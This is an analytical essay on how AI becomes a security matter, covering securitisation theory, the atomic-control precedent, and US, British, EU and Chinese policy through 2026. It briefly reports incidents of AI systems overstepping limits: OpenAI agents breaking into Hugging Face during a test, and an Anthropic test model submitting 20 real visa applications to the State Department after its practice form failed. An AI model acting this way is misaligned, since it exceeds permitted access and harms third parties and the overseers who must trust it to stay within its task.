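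If one company in the story refused to automate, a competitor would take its place. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who fills the roles. Making each AI system obey its owner would therefore not be enough to stop it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea beyond business. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and share ideas. If AI replaces people in these roles because it is cheaper, each institution has less reason to look after human interests. The changes can also reinforce each other, for example when automated companies use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour further automation.

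Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and vote, and that good AI advisers would warn them in time. AI systems that faithfully served their owners could also help those owners negotiate a joint slowdown. But a warning helps little if each firm or country expects to lose by acting alone, and owners with large profits may not want to stop. Kulveit and colleagues base their forecast on familiar incentives, but nobody has yet shown that the process would go as far as they fear.

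Having only one AI developer would not by itself stop the banks, armies and newspapers that used its models from competing with each other, and those that handed over more decisions to AI could still win. The developer could, however, refuse to supply AI for certain roles, or introduce it slowly, without losing customers to a competitor. Governments could try to limit AI's role in similar ways through taxes, and through rules that reserve some decisions for people, while leaving several developers in business.

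Either approach is difficult for one country alone, because if its national project held back automation, another country's economy or army might overtake its own. A world project with authority over how people used its systems could set a slower pace of automation. People would then have to rely on the project to keep to that pace even after it no longer needed their labour or taxes.

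## How an issue becomes a security matter

Governments seldom decide how fast an industry may develop or who may use its products unless people believe their survival is at stake. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how people come to believe this. It is the main work of a group of scholars called the Copenhagen School.

### An actor, a claim and an audience

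In the theory, securitisation begins when someone with authority, usually a political leader, claims that something people value will not survive without urgent action. The thing in danger, called the referent object, is often the state, but it may also be an economy, a way of life or the natural environment. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can use measures that people would normally refuse, such as secrecy, mass surveillance or war. If the audience rejects it, the leader has only made a "securitising move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

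Buzan and colleagues call the claim that an issue is a security matter a speech act, because making it changes the situation as well as describing it. They compare it to betting, giving a promise or naming a ship, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations.

The claim doesn't have to be true. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of research on the theory, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite President George W. Bush, who convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons. The securitisation had still succeeded, because enough people believed the claim at the time.

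A danger can be real without being treated as a security matter. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, roughly 14 times as many as in the attacks of 11 September, but only the attacks led to a war. Securitisation theory can help explain this difference in treatment, but it can't establish which danger deserved more attention or how dangerous AI is.

The audience is the vaguest part of the theory. Buzan and colleagues require a claim to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but they don't explain how to measure this. There may also be several audiences. Before the Iraq war, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. A government might likewise bring AI under security control with the consent of a few legislators and company executives, while most voters paid no attention.

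### Security without speeches

Other scholars, including Didier Bigo, look less at speeches and more at the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. These officials may handle migration, asylum, drug trafficking and terrorism with the same methods and databases. Migration can then become a security matter even if no leader has declared an emergency. Balzacq argues that the European Union's linked databases led some of the staff who used them to see themselves as security professionals.

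Security measures don't have to be extraordinary. Some airports have waiting zones where officials hold travellers not yet allowed into the country. Tugba Basaran found that governments often set up such seemingly exceptional arrangements through ordinary laws, so anyone looking only for emergency powers would miss them.

This approach suits AI well because a defence contract, a rule that laboratory staff need security clearances, or a new export licence could each give security agencies more say over AI without a dramatic announcement. People would have to follow who attends the meetings and who signs the contracts to notice the change.

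*Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) defends the emphasis on public claims. Some routines need no fresh justification because the public accepted the original one long ago. If a routine was never publicly justified, opponents can draw attention to it and make politicians defend it or cut it back. But opponents can do this only if they know what the agencies are doing, which is difficult when the work is secret.

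### Why the Copenhagen School prefers ordinary politics

The Copenhagen School generally regards securitisation as a failure of normal politics. In the long term it prefers desecuritisation, which means returning an issue from emergency handling to ordinary debate, where people can question the evidence, weigh trade-offs and change their minds. Hansen notes that in an emergency, leaders may withhold information that would lead the public to withdraw its consent.

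Wæver developed the idea while studying the easing of tensions between the Cold War blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe tended to treat demands for reform as threats to the state. Western governments and activists tried to reassure communist leaders that change need not be dangerous by talking about détente and human rights instead of security. Reformers would then have more room to work without provoking a crackdown.

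A government can't desecuritise an issue just by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people thinking about threats. Hansen finds four ways an issue can be desecuritised. Rivals may stop treating it as an emergency while their wider conflict continues, or they may resolve the conflict. A new threat may replace the old one. Or people may stop discussing the danger, even though some of them are still exposed to it. If a government dropped AI from its security agenda because companies disliked the scrutiny, it would be silencing the issue without making anyone safer.

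Wæver accepts that some prospects are so alarming that responsible people should securitise them to prevent the worst. The Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritisation therefore doesn't rule out emergency treatment for AI, but those who want it bear the burden of proof.

### Threats to all humanity

Securitisation can also aim to protect something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or the human species. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) calls this macrosecuritisation. The Cold War is an example, because each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and many local conflicts became part of the larger one. An audience is hard to find at this level, because humanity has no legislature that could grant emergency powers in the way Congress can grant them to a president.

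The most powerful states therefore decide whether to act for everyone. In his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why they so often fail to. He surveyed ten attempts to make states treat something as a threat to all humanity. The four that at least partly succeeded concerned biological weapons, the ozone hole, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter (the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war). The failures included international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI.

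Sears then studied three cases in detail, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page: the attempt to control atomic energy (1942-1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968-1972), and AI since 2014. In each case he compared describing the danger as a threat to everyone ("humanity securitisation") with describing it as a threat to one country, usually from another ("national securitisation").

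He used three conditions to explain which description the great powers adopted:

- how stable the balance of power between states was;
- how much influence domestic groups had over the government, and what they wanted;
- what political leaders believed about the threat.

When these conditions favoured describing the issue as a threat to the nation, leaders feared the rival state more than the danger they shared with it, and joint action failed. Agreement between the great powers became possible when the issue was mainly described as a threat to humanity.

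Haydn Belfield, in the memorial essay *Nathan Sears* (2023), doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union broke it and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests adding international limits on missile defences as an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. Because there are only ten cases, these two changes would noticeably alter the overall historical pattern.

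Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Leaders who already distrust each other will probably talk about national security, so changing how they talk might do little to reduce the distrust. Some of the successes may have been easier to achieve than restraint on AI would be. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. AI offers the great powers much larger economic and military gains, so they would give up more by restraining it.

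### The failure to control the atom

The first attempt to control atomic energy shows how a danger to humanity can turn into a contest between states. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was ready. They rejected the idea and kept the project secret.

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments publicly took up the idea. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed to it in December. The UN General Assembly created the commission in January 1946, in its first resolution, and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons.

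In March an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan that owed much to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country misusing its own atomic plants, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous facilities. If no country could legally have such a facility of its own, the discovery of one would be a clear warning. In the terms used for AI, the committee wanted one international project to replace the national ones.

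President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch added to it swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto this punishment in the Security Council. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*).

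Baruch spoke on behalf of humanity, but the order of the steps in his plan protected the United States. Other countries would accept international control first, and the Americans would give up their bombs only when the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto.

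Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building one.

Both governments' actions outside the talks made trust even harder. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In August it passed a law that severely restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

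The case fits Sears's finding, since both governments acknowledged the common danger and then prioritised the danger from each other. But it doesn't prove that describing the common danger better would have saved the talks. Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, and his spies had told him about their project well before Hiroshima.

Nobody has superintelligence yet, so an agreement not to build it would not require one side to disarm while the other waited. This makes one obstacle to agreement smaller for AI, but the advantage will disappear if one country builds superintelligence.

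### Two descriptions of the same machine

If a new AI model could find and exploit flaws in almost any software, officials could describe it in at least four ways, and each description would make a different response seem natural.

| Description | What needs protection | Source of the danger | Natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger to humanity | Everyone | The technology itself | Restraint, agreed between rivals |
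| A danger from a rival | The nation | A hostile state that gets it first | Speed and secrecy |
| A risk to manage | Networks and public services | Many possible causes | Testing, repairs and safety margins |
| An ordinary policy question | Various interests | No particular source | Weighing the costs and benefits |

The third row draws on a distinction between threats, which justify exceptional measures, and risks, which call for precautions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply this distinction to American texts about AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They favour managing AI as a risk because they think this makes lasting cooperation easier.

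All four descriptions could be accurate at once, and some measures make sense under more than one of them. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, would hinder both rival states and terrorists. Their policy implications conflict over pace, because a country can't slow down for humanity's sake while hurrying to beat a rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecasts a government-led AGI project, is the main example of the second description. Critics drawing on Sears's work point out that the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the danger that AGI poses to humanity. They argue that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to be forecasting.

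A government that justified its AI project as a race would find it hard to pause, as Hadshar and Davidson fear. Aschenbrenner hopes that America could get far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety. But the government would have built that lead by convincing people, including its own security agencies, that national survival depended on winning. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead, and an agency that exists to win an AI race may have similar trouble recognising that it has already won.

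The critics also think Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause too quickly. If AGI is as expensive as he expects, governments may never pay for it unless someone convinces them they must. If AGI were not framed as a matter of national survival, it might arrive later, and states might find it easier to leave alone. This argument is weaker if private investors are willing to pay.

Defenders of the essay reply that its main claims are factual, so critics should show that they are false instead of calling them dangerous. They argue that if AI will transform military power, governments will notice whatever anyone writes. Some readers who share the worry about securitisation also doubt that words are decisive, because military and economic incentives may matter as much or more.

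The history of the atomic bomb offers some support to both sides. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000. The letter had brought the subject to the president's attention, but the United States began a large, well-funded effort only after British scientists provided better evidence in 1941, when they calculated that a bomb was feasible.

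Describing AI as a danger from a rival can also shape policy in less dramatic ways. Abiri argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a nearly irresistible case against meaningful regulation. Any rule that slows a company down then seems to help China. Companies have an obvious reason to encourage this view. Amazon advised the US government in 2025 that "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

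The rival may respond in kind. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that in a security dilemma, a state that acts to protect itself can alarm others that can't tell whether its purpose is defensive. If their precautions then alarm the first state, they all end up less secure.

### A prediction that may come true because people believe it

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht argued that people were treating securitisation as inevitable when it was not. He defines securitisation as any shift of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial control to the national security establishment. This definition is closer to Bigo's focus on agencies than to the Copenhagen School's on speeches.

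Leicht saw little sign at the time that AI was becoming a security matter. American defence spending on AI was small, and he knew of no large military purchase of AI chips. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke mostly about civilian uses. The government also had less reason to step in than it had with the atomic bomb, because private investors were already paying for AI and companies could sell each improvement to ordinary customers.

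One reason so many people predicted securitisation, Leicht points out, is that several groups stood to gain from it. Leading AI companies could win government contracts that newcomers would struggle to compete for, and defence firms would get more business. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a consumer product. Some people may have said "the government will step in" simply to mean that AI would be very important.

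Researchers and campaigners who believed the predictions of a security debate then rewrote their proposals to suit it, and funders followed. Leicht joked about hurriedly renaming the safety institute, and Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Each adjustment made the predictions look more accurate, while fewer people asked whether securitisation was a good idea.

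Leicht gives five reasons to resist:

- Secrecy would weaken democratic oversight and let officials dismiss outside experts as uninformed.
- The change would be very hard to reverse once agencies had budgets and companies had contracts to protect.
- Other countries would have less access to advanced AI, which could increase inequality and the risk of war.
- Less competition and investment could damage the industry that had put America ahead.
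- A military race could lead developers to cut more corners than a commercial one.

He overstates the second reason when he calls securitisation "irreversible". The US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but after years of pressure from companies and campaigners it took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and considerably relaxed the remaining controls in 2000. Encryption, however, had a large civilian market and a public that could study the technology, and a secret AI project might lack both.

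Leicht concedes that a shock could overcome the obstacles he describes, and that government intervention may become almost necessary at some level of capability. Since he wrote, the US government has used emergency powers against AI developers, and officials have considered limiting the best models to trusted partners. Predictions of securitisation could have helped bring about these steps. The steps could also be a response to models that have become much more dangerous, and officials might then have taken them even if nobody had predicted securitisation.

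### The case for treating AI as an emergency

If AI could cause a catastrophe, there are good reasons to want the state's full attention. Companies probably can't protect their models from the most capable foreign spies without help from security agencies. Only governments can sign a treaty with a rival state, and they would need their intelligence services to check whether the rival was complying. Governments can also spend money quickly in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government committed billions of dollars to vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

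Critics of securitisation can answer that a state doesn't need an emergency to do most of this. Legislatures fund regulators, license dangerous technologies and set security rules for companies through ordinary laws. Whether ordinary laws are enough for AI depends on how much time legislatures have. A licensing law that takes five years to pass would be of little use if the dangerous systems arrived within two years.

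In *When is securitization morally required*, the political theorist Rita Floyd distinguishes between when a government is allowed to securitise a threat and when it is obliged to. It may do so when it expects securitisation to be the best available response. It has a duty to do so only when plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed.

The test for a duty is hard to apply to AI, because the first clear proof that ordinary regulation had failed might be the catastrophe itself. The test for permission is more useful, since a government can apply it before a catastrophe. But it relies heavily on the judgement of officials, who may gain power if they decide there is an emergency.

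Calling it a threat to all humanity doesn't remove this problem. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a dominant state could present its own interests as those of humanity. They also think emergency measures may spread further when the target is a distant risk instead of a direct threat. A government can defeat an enemy, but it can never remove every condition that might lead to a disaster, so it may always find a reason for more surveillance.

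Sears had similar doubts about his own work. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he admitted that his aim of "creating humanity" had led him to neglect the differences between people. He thought different communities might fear different threats and want different protection, and he asked who would define humanity, and for what ends.

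## How far the United States, China and Europe treat AI as a security matter

The way a government talks about AI sometimes doesn't match the powers it gives its security agencies. It can describe AI as a grave danger without giving those agencies any more say over it, or give them new powers while talking only about growth and jobs.

### The same words in three sets of documents

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied the language of laws, executive orders and strategies from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They assumed that all three had securitised AI and asked why the resulting rules were so different.

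They turned each set of documents into a network of terms, with links between terms that tend to appear within 15 words of each other. Common words appear near almost everything, so Guo and Zhang used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which allows for chance:

NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain the term x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose two terms each appear in 10 per cent of the stretches. They would appear together in 1 per cent by chance, which gives a score of 0. If they appear together in 5 per cent, the score is 0.54, and if they always appear together, it is 1.

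Guo and Zhang then calculated how many other terms each term is linked to (degree centrality) and how well connected those linked terms are (eigenvector centrality). They treat degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as a sign of the mechanisms it uses to deal with that problem.

| Documents | Central problem | Machinery | Terms closest to "safety" |
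|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Health, security |
| United States | Risk | Education, employment, finance | Robustness, reliability |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Generated content, labelling | Stability, testing |

In Guo and Zhang's reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs approval before sale, often from independent certifiers called notified bodies. The United States treats it as a system that should perform reliably, with different rules for schools, employers and banks. China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. Similar talk of threats leads to different institutions because each government assigns the threat to the kind of bureaucracy it already has.

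They go further and argue that the three are governing different things under the same name, so technical adjustments can't bring their rules into line. That seems too strong, because the EU and the United States regulate products differently yet have accepted some of each other's tests for goods such as telecommunications equipment since 1998.

Some of the numbers also give only weak support to Guo and Zhang's description of *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political concerns. Its degree centrality is 0.286, the same as that of "safety" in the European and American networks. *Anquan* scores 0.05 on betweenness, the usual measure of how far a term acts as a bridge, while "algorithm" scores 0.29. *Anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so it was likely to cover more topics than "safety" does.

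The American results are based on little data. "Finance" is among the top three terms for machinery, although it occurs only six times. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so part of the network reflects a policy that had ended a year before the study was published.

Even with better data, the method could only show which words appear together. It can't show whether an audience believed a claim about a threat, or whether a government took exceptional measures as a result. It also misses classified directives and private meetings, and Guo and Zhang accept that officials may not follow the documents.

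Vocabulary can also change while policy stays the same. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order replacing "artificial intelligence" in official use. American officials now say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, including systems far below what researchers call superintelligence. This change alone would give a new network of American documents a different centre.

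### Companies and the story of a race

Government documents also leave out the companies, which have often presented AI as a contest between nations. In March 2025 OpenAI presented its copyright dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national strength, telling the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones lost access to copyrighted work.

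In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help bring one about. In an April 2026 study, he and colleagues examined the role of technology companies in the "AI race" story. The companies' motives are a reason to check their claims, but don't make those claims false. Public evidence would also be scarce if China were racing in secret.

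Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, separates commercial AI from "state-grade" AI, which governments build for their armies and intelligence services, and expects the second to be much easier to securitise. Researchers and customers use commercial systems every day, so they can compare a politician's warnings with their own experience, but hardly anyone has seen a rival state's military AI, so few people can contradict an alarming description of it.

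Max names three conditions under which commercial AI could become a security matter too:

- its abilities come closer to giving a state a decisive military advantage;
- governments move the work behind security clearances, so that fewer people have experience of it;
- rivalry between states has already made the audience receptive.

The second condition means that secrecy can create the ignorance on which later claims depend. If a government classifies its AI work, people know less about the work and are easier to persuade that it had to be classified.

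The events of 2026 cast doubt on the theory's assumption that familiarity is reassuring. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and many of the people most alarmed by such incidents work with these models daily. People also learn very little about whether a chatbot can break into a network by using it to write emails. The growing abilities of commercial models, Max's first condition, may matter more than how many people have used them.

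Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive military rivalry, citing energy trade between the EU and Russia, which continued through years of political crisis. But trade can outlast hostility and then collapse quickly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian pipeline gas fell from more than 40 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 to about 8 per cent in 2023.

### America's Manhattan Project language and its task force

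In early 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, and said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces, says America is in a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort required to the original Manhattan Project.

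The order behind the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department and its national laboratories to build a computing platform where researchers can train AI on the government's scientific data. Beaumont (2025), of the Associated Press, describes the mission as an effort to work with technology companies and universities on scientific discoveries, and as part of Trump's push to make AI an engine of the economy. The order doesn't merge the frontier developers or set out to build AGI. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the mission began with a public signing and an invitation to outside partners.

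In *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze argues that AI came out of private companies and the same commercial thinking that produced search engines and targeted advertising. The government would therefore have to take control of an existing industry, which is a different task from founding a secret laboratory. Tooze argues that the Manhattan Project comparison is meant to sound urgent but also reassuring, since it suggests that the state has AI under control.

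The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a larger institutional change, though the language is milder. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes his description of its mandate, which is to coordinate the federal effort so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. He named no enemy and did not say that anyone's survival was at stake. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

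Its chair, however, is the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, so the head of the intelligence agencies now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

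Two of the four therefore come from the security establishment and two from civilian agencies. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the country's financial markets regulator, and Trump may have chosen him more for who he is than for the office he holds. But an intelligence director relies on intelligence staff, and much of what they know is secret.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force will commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The Force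 discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

That restraint fits the administration's general approach. In September, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

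The Force took its clearest step towards securitisation, an administrative one, after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process.

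So a Pentagon official will design the channel through which private companies report their failures to the government, a job that a civilian regulator could have done. Bigo looks for this kind of change in the daily work of officials. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, likewise gives the National Security Agency a role in the secure deployment of frontier models.

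### A British name and a European exemption

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI.

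The institute remained in the civilian science department and kept publishing research and working on how people might lose control of AI. The new name changed fairly little for researchers interested in catastrophic risks, but it mattered more to people who had hoped the institute would study discrimination.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress security. Within four months, in June 2025, the US Commerce Department also dropped the word "safety", turning its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American change was partly an objection to how people had invoked security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that they had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

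The main evidence of how far the European Union treats AI as a security matter is an exemption in its AI Act, which does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. If a police force later uses an exempt system against ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

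The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, which helps explain the exemption. This may also partly explain why the European documents in Guo and Zhang's results cover certificates and health, since the EU has little authority to legislate on intelligence and defence. National governments handle those matters themselves. The French armed forces ministry, for instance, has an agreement with the AI developer Mistral. A study of EU texts would therefore understate how far European governments treat AI as a security matter.

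The exemption also gives governments a reason to securitise AI. A government that describes a surveillance system as a tool of national security can avoid the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. It doesn't need to declare an emergency or persuade the public of anything. Other European and national laws still apply, but their rules about AI are less detailed.

The EU AI Act regulates civilian AI in terms of risk. It places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models because those models could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That list is broad enough to include a catastrophe, but the Act treats catastrophe as a risk for companies to assess and reduce, along with more ordinary harms.

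### China's several audiences

Most studies of securitisation deal with democracies, where leaders need voters or legislators to accept that an issue is a security matter. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government needed to convince local governments, companies, scholars and the public, whose efforts it wanted to mobilise. The claim that AI is a security matter was persuasive partly because many Chinese people associate technological backwardness with foreign domination in the nineteenth century. The Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power and the growing rivalry with the United States also strengthened the claim.

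Zeng also thought the strategy could backfire. If Beijing presents AI as a tool of national power to inspire people at home, foreign governments hear it too, and may refuse to buy Chinese products or share research.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

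The draft is a security measure in the sense that it would give the state a say over where the most valuable technology goes. The commerce ministry explained it in much more ordinary terms, saying that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. It did not present the draft as a matter of survival. Companies still have a lot at stake, because they must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while they wait for a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

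A month later, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

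In Buzan and Wæver's terms, the essay is a move towards macrosecuritisation, since it presents the technology as a greater threat than a rival country. It is only a move because, although *Qiushi* tells officials which views the Party accepts, an essay there doesn't limit how fast any Chinese company may train a model. The essay also appeared in the month when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so it may have had a diplomatic purpose, and it could be hard to tell from the text whether the warning was sincere.

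The American texts focus more on leadership. Both the Genesis order and the Force's mandate describe a country that must stay ahead, which could be a claim about security, prosperity or prestige. If *Qiushi*'s warning became policy, China would have a reason to accept limits that also bound its rivals, but a government whose stated aim is to lead has such a reason only if it comes to believe that the race itself is dangerous.

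### What remains of Leicht's case

Leicht argued in March 2025 that neither country was yet treating AI as a security matter. His definition depends on who makes the decisions, and by that definition the United States has since changed a good deal. The intelligence director chairs the main AI task force, and the Pentagon is designing the reporting system. The Copenhagen School looks instead for exceptional measures, and the task force has so far done little beyond making demands of companies that had signed a voluntary accord.

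Leicht's point that the Pentagon had only a few small AI contracts is out of date. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Leicht also saw no strong effort to prepare the armed forces for AI, but in the same document the White House now promises the world's leading "AI-enabled fighting force". The sums remain modest, since the four 2025 contracts could total $800 million, about a thousandth of a year's defence spending.

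Leicht's economic argument has held up better, since private investors and paying customers still fund frontier AI. He also expected the technology investors in Trump's coalition to oppose heavy intervention, and the administration's reluctance to write new rules is consistent with that. But he thought a reluctance to spend money and interfere with business would hold back the security agencies too, and the Super Intelligence Force has given them a larger role while costing little and regulating nobody.

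Leicht observed that China's Communist Party was treating AI developers more like car makers than military contractors. The draft export controls weaken the comparison, since a car maker can usually sell its best model abroad. It still fits better than a comparison with military contractors, because no state allows them to give their best weapons to anyone who wants them. On 4 November, less than three weeks after the government published the draft, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download.

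## What security powers do to oversight at home

Security powers let American officials skip most of the normal process for regulating an industry. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and give reasons for its decision, which often takes more than a year. Companies can ask a court to check those reasons against the evidence, and legislators and outside experts can read the same documents.

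### How the checks weaken

The change usually starts when officials classify the evidence of a danger. Only people with security clearances can then read it, and most of them work for the government or its contractors. Decisions tend to move to the agencies that hold the evidence, since nobody else can judge it. If the danger seems urgent, those agencies act before they explain their reasons, so a company may have lost its customers before a judge or a congressional committee looks at the case. A hurried decision also leaves few documents to examine, and judges who know less than the officials are reluctant to overrule them on national security. Outside researchers are in the weakest position, because officials can dismiss them as uninformed, as Leicht warned.

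There are good reasons to accept some of this. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal or misuse a model, and they can't publish what they know without exposing their sources. Keeping a test of a model's hacking ability secret avoids giving attackers hints and prevents developers from training their models on its questions. Security powers can also stop a dangerous release within hours, whereas a voluntary scheme fails as soon as one developer refuses to cooperate.

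### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

Within ten days in June 2026, the US government went from inviting developers to cooperate to forcing one of them to withdraw its best models.

The White House order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A company could give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the scheme authorised compulsory licensing of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The standard was secret, but officials could share the results with developers and researchers.

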